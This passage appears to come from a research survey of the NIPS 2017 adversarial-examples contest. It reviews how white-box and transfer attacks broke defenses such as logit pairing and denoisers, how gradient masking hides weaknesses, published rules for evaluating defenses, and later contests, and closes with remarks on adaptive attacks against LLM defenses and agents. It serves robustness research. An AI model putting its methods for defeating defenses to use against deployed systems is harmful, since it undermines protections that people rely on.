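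The robustness claim for adversarial logit pairing lasted about four months. In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) ran Kannan and colleagues' own evaluation code on the released ImageNet model with 100 PGD steps instead of 20, and accuracy dropped sharply. Under Engstrom and colleagues' own PGD attack, with up to 1,000 steps, accuracy was 0.6%, and the attack produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time. Plots of the loss around individual images showed a bumpier surface than an ordinary network's, which slowed attacks but did not stop them. Kannan and colleagues accepted the result for that model and replied privately that their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

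Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, tested a different released model, built for a smaller version of ImageNet. At a perturbation limit of 16/255, its accuracy was 31.8% under ten PGD steps, 10.0% under 400 larger steps, and 3.6% when they restarted the longer attack from 100 random points. They found that logit pairing may have helped on some smaller datasets, but on the small ImageNet, adding it to full adversarial training raised accuracy under attack only from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered accuracy on clean images from 41.2% to 37.0%.

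White-box access therefore isn't enough by itself. Kannan and colleagues had given their attacker everything except enough steps.

### Measuring what an attack misses

Uesato and colleagues have a name for the common problem. A model's true adversarial risk is its expected loss when every image gets the worst permitted alteration. Researchers can't compute that, so they report the loss under some particular attack $a$. The difference is the model's obscurity to that attack:

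$$\mathrm{Obscurity}(\theta, a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|x'-x\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \ell\big(m_\theta(x'), y\big)\Big] - \mathbb{E}\Big[\ell\big(m_\theta(a(x)), y\big)\Big]$$

Here $m_\theta$ is the model with parameters $\theta$. If the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, obscurity is the accuracy under attack $a$ minus the accuracy under the best possible attack. Nobody knows the second accuracy, but any attack stronger than $a$ gives a lower bound on the difference.

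| Defense and budget | Accuracy under weaker attack | Accuracy under stronger attack | Obscurity to the weaker attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Denoiser, 2/255 | 75% (classifier only) | 0% (PGD through both networks) | 75 points |
| Random resizing, 2/255 | 36% (21 fixed patterns) | about 1% (fresh random patterns) | at least 35 points |
| Ensemble-trained network, up to 16/255 | 47.1% (transferred) | 1.3% (white-box) | at least 46 points |
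| Logit pairing, 16/255 | 27.9% (at most 10 steps) | 0.6% (up to 1,000 steps) | at least 27 points |

The logit pairing row is the least reliable because its two figures come from different copies of the model. For the row above it, Kannan and colleagues computed the transferred attack on a network trained with logit pairing.

The accuracy a defense gains from obscurity depends on the attack and can't exceed the defense's accuracy under that attack. For TSAIL's contest entry, this limit was 11.8 points under the most damaging attack and 86.4 points under TSAIL's own attack.

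To test whether adversarial training hides a network's weaknesses in the same way, Uesato and colleagues trained a network on multi-step attacks using CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. They then attacked it at 8/255 with a method that never uses the network's gradients. The method estimates a direction by comparing the loss at pairs of nearby points, so an uneven loss surface is less likely to mislead it. The network's accuracy was 47% under PGD and 51% under the gradient-free attack. For only 0.2% of images, the gradient-free attack succeeded and PGD failed. The same attack had cut the accuracy of two other defenses to 10% or less, so its failure to beat PGD here is some evidence, though not proof, that the network has no hidden weaknesses.

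### From the published methods to the contest entries

None of the 2018 papers describes an attack on a complete contest entry. TSAIL's entry averaged the logits of four defended classifiers, but Athalye and Carlini describe their target as a denoiser in front of a standard classifier. Uesato and colleagues deliberately tested the components of defenses separately to isolate the effect of each idea. The second-place entry combined random resizing with the ensemble-trained network, averaged its predictions over 30 random patterns, and flipped images at random. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero on a version that used an ordinary Inception v3. Xie and colleagues' strongest attack had left the version with the ensemble-trained network at 86.1% accuracy, and neither group of attackers measured that version again.

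Still, the full entries would very probably have failed too. TSAIL's entry averages four differentiable systems, so it is also differentiable, and PGD can attack it with roughly four times the computation needed for one system. A perturbation that must fool all four is harder to find, but the contest allowed a perturbation budget up to eight times the one at which a single denoiser failed.

The second-place entry drew sizes from a narrower range than the published method, which leaves 3,794 patterns, or twice that with flips. Averaging over 30 of them makes the output steadier, which should help an attacker who is already optimizing the average. The entry's other component, the ensemble-trained network, has about 1% accuracy under white-box attack, so it would have contributed little robustness. When Athalye and colleagues tested another defense from their set on top of an adversarially trained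 network, that defense added no robustness.

The white-box attacks disproved the claims about white-box robustness in the two teams' papers. The contest scores still hold, because they measured how well each defense resisted attackers without full access to it. Uesato and colleagues likewise called much of the reported progress on white-box robustness illusory, but credited both the denoiser and ensemble adversarial training with real progress against black-box attacks.

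Athalye and Carlini argued that any serious attacker would suspect a defense, and that in their experience, defenses that fail against white-box attacks usually fail against black-box ones too. They were right about the denoiser, which Dong and colleagues broke with transferred attacks within about a year.

### White-box accuracy in 2026

Adversarially trained ImageNet models now do far better than the denoiser, which Athalye and Carlini's attack reduced to 0% accuracy at a budget of 4/255. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the top model on RobustBench classifies 62.12% of images correctly under AutoAttack at the same budget, and 78.80% of clean images. That model is a Swin-L network with an extra step, MeanSparse, applied after training. The newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so better ones may exist elsewhere.

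These figures are also upper bounds, since a stronger attack could lower them, but there are signs that much less obscurity remains than in 2018. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested 17 other RobustBench models on 1,000 ImageNet images at 4/255. A Swin-B model from 2024 scored 55.6% under 100 steps of PGD and 53.1% under AutoAttack, a drop of 2.5 points. Another 2024 model, a wide ResNet-50, dropped 6 points, from 48.4% to 42.4%. By comparison, switching to a stronger attack had lowered the denoiser's score by 75 points.

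This robustness comes with lower accuracy on clean images. Bunzel found that the 30 adversarially trained ImageNet models on RobustBench were on average 8.5 points less accurate than ordinary networks of matching design. TSAIL's denoiser had reduced clean accuracy by less than one point.

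## The evaluation rules researchers drew, and the case for the contest's design

The leading defenses that were broken in 2018 had passed tests designed by their own creators. In February 2019 Carlini and colleagues from Google Brain, MIT and the University of Tübingen published rules for testing defenses. The group included Athalye, who with Carlini had broken both leading contest methods, and Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had helped organize the contest. They cite 17 papers, several older than the contest, that had found flaws in published defenses, so the rules respond to mistakes across the field rather than to the contest alone.

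### How the contest measures up to the rules

Researchers who propose a defense must state a precise threat model. Without one, nobody can test their claim, because either no experiment could contradict it or a trivial one would. The contest met this rule because its organizers fixed the attacker's goal, access, limit on pixel changes and computing time in advance, and applied the same terms to everyone.

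The computing limit is harder to defend. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could compute 100 gradient steps but not 1,000. The limit also didn't count work done beforehand. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), in *CAAD 2018*, describe winning both attack tracks of the 2018 Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses, a sequel that gave attackers about a fifth of the time per image. Their non-targeted entry used a network trained in advance to produce perturbations. With a budget of 32/255, it fooled TSAIL's 2017 defense on all 1,000 development images. TSAIL's own momentum attack, cut to seven steps to meet the time limit, fooled the same defense on 69.9%.

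The next rule is to assume that the attacker knows how the defense works. Security researchers call this Kerckhoffs' principle, and Carlini and colleagues apply it even to black-box threat models. A defender may keep a small secret, like a cryptographic key, if it is easy to replace after a leak and attackers can't extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers qualify as long as the attacker knows their distribution.

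The contest broke this rule, since attackers had to guess which defenses they would face. The random size and position that the second-place defense chose for each image were a legitimate secret, but the defense also benefited from attackers not knowing that it resized images at all. TSAIL's denoiser had no secret that the team could replace without training a new denoiser.

Carlini and colleagues also advise researchers to attack the complete defense with methods designed for it. Existing attacks were tuned against earlier defenses, so they may fail on a new one for reasons unrelated to robustness. The contest broke this rule by design. Attackers could use their scores in the development rounds to adapt to the field as a whole, but not to any particular entry. However, Carlini and colleagues wrote their advice for white-box evaluations, and they accept that someone protecting a spam detector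 from outsiders without access needs a very different test.

The checks for gradient masking mostly don't apply to the contest. They compare attacks that should differ in strength: attacks with many steps should beat those with one, white-box attacks should beat transferred ones, and allowing larger perturbations should never help the defense. Contest attackers computed gradients on public networks rather than on the submitted defenses, so a defense's masked gradients couldn't directly weaken their attacks. Carlini and colleagues recommend transfer attacks as one way to expose masking. The contest ran more than a hundred attacks on every defense, but it produced no white-box results to compare them with.

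The contest's reporting also fell short. The organizers published the average score and, later, the worst-attack score, but not the per-image worst case, although they had the data from running every attack against every defense. Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) later computed a version of the per-image worst case in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*. They ran five top attacks from 2017 against TSAIL's defense and gave credit for an image only if the defense classified all five altered copies correctly. Its accuracy was 0.04%, or 13.4% without the two most damaging attacks, which came from Preferred Networks and the fifth-place entrant.

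This test used a budget of 32/255, twice the contest's maximum, so it doesn't show what TSAIL would have scored in 2017. But the larger budget doesn't fully explain the result, because a network that Xie and colleagues had adversarially trained with multi-step attacks, also at no more than 16/255, kept 43.1% accuracy in the same test.

The contest did well on releasing code and models. Sharma and colleagues report that the rules required entrants to open-source their submissions. Carlini and colleagues show why this matters with the white-box attacks of 2018, for which Athalye, Carlini and Wagner spent five times as long rebuilding the defenses as evaluating them. Releasing a different model from the one in the paper, as happened with logit pairing, defeats much of the purpose.

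Carlini and colleagues also expect attackers to stay within a defense's stated threat model. An attack that exceeds it may be useful research, but they don't count it as a break. By this standard, the 2018 white-box attacks didn't refute the contest's results because they exceeded its threat model, but the 2019 transfer attack by Dong and colleagues stayed within it.

### Why passing the checks isn't proof

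Carlini and colleagues call their checklist "neither necessary nor sufficient". They expect some useless defenses to pass every item, and they note that the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, one of the strongest defenses known, fails some of them.

In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) found a defense that passes a standard set of checks for masked gradients but still depends on masking. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had listed five common signs of masked gradients and warned that the list might be incomplete. Several later teams still treated the absence of all five as proof that their defenses were sound. One such defense adds random noise inside a network and learns how much to add.

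Popovic and colleagues tested it on 100 ImageNet classes with perturbations of up to 4/255. An adversarially trained network kept 50.9% accuracy under ten steps of PGD, and adding noise to its weights raised this to 60.6%. When the attack averaged its gradients over 25 random draws, accuracy with the noise fell to 44.5%, below the 50.9% without it, so the noise had made the network slightly weaker and its weaknesses harder to find.

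Adaptive testing can fail in the same way. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) report in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defenses tested with adaptive attacks by their own authors rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They then attacked thirteen recent defenses from leading conferences, almost all of which had undergone such tests, and substantially reduced the accuracy of every one. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different ideas, so the result isn't an estimate of how often defenses fail in general.

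Tramèr and colleagues needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones tried by the researchers who proposed the defenses. Those researchers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adapting it to their own. Others had chosen a loss function whose highest value didn't correspond to a wrong label, so even a perfect search could fail to find an adversarial example. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because each defense needs its own analysis. If they are right, no fixed collection of attacks, however large, can replace that analysis.

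### The case for attackers without access

The same study supports the organizers' case for independent attackers. The researchers who developed those thirteen defenses knew about adaptive attacks and still overestimated how robust their defenses were. Independent scrutiny is scarce outside contests. Carlini and colleagues estimate that only one paper re-evaluates earlier defenses for every ten that propose new ones.

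Kurakin and colleagues concluded from the 95% average that practical applications might achieve a "reasonable level of robustness" in the black-box case, though they acknowledged that worst-case accuracy was lower. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023) defend this position more fully in *PubDef*. They consider the white-box attacker unrealistic and argue that preparing for one lowers accuracy on ordinary images too much. Their attacker can use any public model built for the same task, but can't train a new one or query the target many times. They leave the remaining threats to conventional security measures, such as keeping weights secret, limiting query rates and watching for suspicious use.

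Their defense, PubDef, is close to ensemble adversarial training. It trains a network on adversarial examples computed on a few fixed public models (three for ImageNet), chosen because they had been trained differently. They tested it with 11 attack algorithms on 24 public models and reported accuracy against the most damaging combination. PubDef scored about 62%, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model of the same architecture. It lost about two points of clean accuracy relative to an undefended network, while the adversarially trained model lost 17.

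Carlini and colleagues note that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness. That is true of any single model, but the model with the best white-box score isn't necessarily the best against transferred attacks, and here it wasn't. A defender who is sure that attackers will have no access to the model therefore loses some robustness to transferred attacks by preparing for attackers who do. However, the 11 algorithms were those available in 2023, and this result may not hold against later attacks, since the contest's baseline also looked strong against the attacks of its day.

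Studies of real attackers support part of the argument. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, including researchers from Meta and Norton, cites abundant evidence that real attackers use simple tactics. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies this to systems that monitor networks for intruders. Outsiders can't see such a system's gradients, and its operators don't give them a way to query it. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews supposedly real-world attacks and notes that academics carried out some of them without malice, and others wouldn't have achieved a real attacker's goals.

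In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues compared the threat models of the six most studied attacks with how people use AI. One mismatch is that researchers often study a model in isolation, while in practice it is one component of a larger system.

This evidence counts against white-box testing, but it does little to support the contest's design. An attacker who never computes gradients doesn't resemble the contest's attackers either, since the winning entry computed them on eight networks at once. The absence of gradients also doesn't make a system safe. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker could try random changes and keep whichever worked best.

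Critics of the contest's assumptions reply that methods don't stay secret. The baseline's weights became public during the contest, and the winning methods soon after it ended. Critics also point out that real attackers can often query a system, even if they see only its final answer. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker can recover useful gradients from such answers.

Sitawarin and colleagues respond that queries matter less where a failed attempt exposes the attacker, as in authentication or malware detection. That is plausible for a login system, but much less so for a malware detector that attackers can install on their own computers and test as often as they like. The no-query assumption therefore needs a separate argument for each system.

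### Small pixel changes as a model of real attacks

The contest's pixel limit is also a questionable description of real attacks. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of a spammer who alters an image to get past a filter, but a spammer doesn't need to keep every pixel within 16/255 of its original value. Cropping, rotating or redrawing the image would work just as well if people could still read the message. Similarly, a malware writer only needs the altered program to keep working.

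*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018), which Goodfellow co-wrote, proposes that anyone who studies a set of rules for security reasons should, at minimum, describe one realistic situation that fits those rules. The spam example fits the contest's assumption that attackers can submit exact pixel values, but not its limit on how much they can change those values.

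Carlini and colleagues call pixel-bounded threat models "highly limited" but still find them useful, because they are precise and because a model that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with fewer restrictions. A real system that scores low under the contest's rules is therefore probably vulnerable, but a high score is weak evidence of safety because less restricted attackers could still succeed.

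### How later contests changed the rules

Three successors, all from 2018, each changed a different part of the design.

| Contest | Attackers' access to a defense | Limit on changes | How a defense succeeded |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NIPS 2017 | None | 4 to 16/255 | High average accuracy over all attacks |
| Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses 2018 | None | 32/255 | Correct on an image under every attack |
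| Adversarial Vision Challenge 2018 | Up to 1,000 queries per image | No fixed limit | Forcing attackers to make large changes |
| Unrestricted Adversarial Examples (proposal) | Full | None, if people agree on the label | No confident errors for 90 days |

The Competition on Adversarial Attacks and Defenses kept nearly the same rules as in 2017, except that it scored each image all-or-nothing. Xie and colleagues report that a defense received credit for an image only if it correctly classified the versions from all 48 attackers. Their entry won with 50.6%, and the runner-up scored 40.8%. Every other team scored below 10%, many of them below 1%.

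Unlike TSAIL's denoiser, the 2018 winner also withstood white-box attacks fairly well. Through multi-step adversarial training, it learns to filter noise from the network's internal features. With perturbations of up to 16/255, its accuracy was 56.0% under ten steps of PGD and 40.4% under 100 steps, although these were targeted attacks, which are usually weaker than untargeted ones. Stricter scoring may have favored a sounder defense, but the methods had improved too. Xie and colleagues trained their models on 128 graphics processors, taking about 52 hours for one large baseline. Most entrants in 2017 could not have matched that computing power.

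The Adversarial Vision Challenge, which Kurakin co-organized, let attackers tailor their images to each model. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, wrote that defending against the general-purpose attacks of 2017 was "much simpler" than resisting attacks on a specific model. Attackers saw only the model's chosen label for each query. The score of a model $m$ was

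$$\mathrm{median}_{s \in S}\; \min_{a \in A_5} \big\| s - \hat{s}_a(s, m) \big\|_2$$

where $S$ is the set of test images, $A_5$ the five best attacks, and $\hat{s}_a(s,m)$ the altered version of image $s$ with which attack $a$ fools the model. The double bars measure the overall size of the change. The minimum applies to each image separately, as in the per-image worst case. The median has a drawback, though: a model could fail under tiny changes on 40% of images and still score well. The rules also required a model to give the same answer whenever it saw the same image, which would have barred the second-place defense of 2017 as submitted.

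*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) went furthest from the 2017 design. It proposed a contest in which a model must tell birds from bicycles and may abstain when unsure, as long as it correctly classifies at least 80% of a set of ordinary images. Attackers receive the code and the trained model, and can submit any picture that human judges unanimously label a bird or a bicycle. The task is much easier than sorting photographs into a thousand classes, but one confident mistake defeats the defense, however well it performs on average.

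### Evaluation practice in 2025 and 2026

Testing of image classifiers has improved since 2017. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) credits the improvement to public leaderboards, which run the same attacks on every model and exclude defenses that are hard to test because they use randomness or steps without gradients. Such a rule would have excluded the defenses that placed second and third in 2017.

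Researchers still find serious problems in robustness evaluation. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) warns that tests of attacks are often flawed, and presents AttackBench, a common protocol for finding which implementations come closest to a model's true worst case. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, reports that published evidence contradicts two widespread assumptions: that a fixed set of attacks can establish safety, and that an average approximates the worst case. TSAIL's 2017 scores had already shown how far apart the average and the worst case can be. Evaluation methods now matter legally too, because the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be robust but doesn't specify how to test them.

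*Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (2025) attributes slow progress on even small image perturbations partly to poor evaluations, and predicts that language models will be even harder to evaluate. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) finds that most security tests of language-model agents still use a fixed attack strategy, and that defenses typically do worse against attackers who adapt.

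Outside scrutiny of defenses may also become rarer. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* reports that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 published defenses. It argues that independent researchers are unlikely to break language model defenses in the same way, because attacking these models takes so much computing and effort that many researchers will lack the means or the incentive. A contest like Google Brain's can give them both the means and the incentive.
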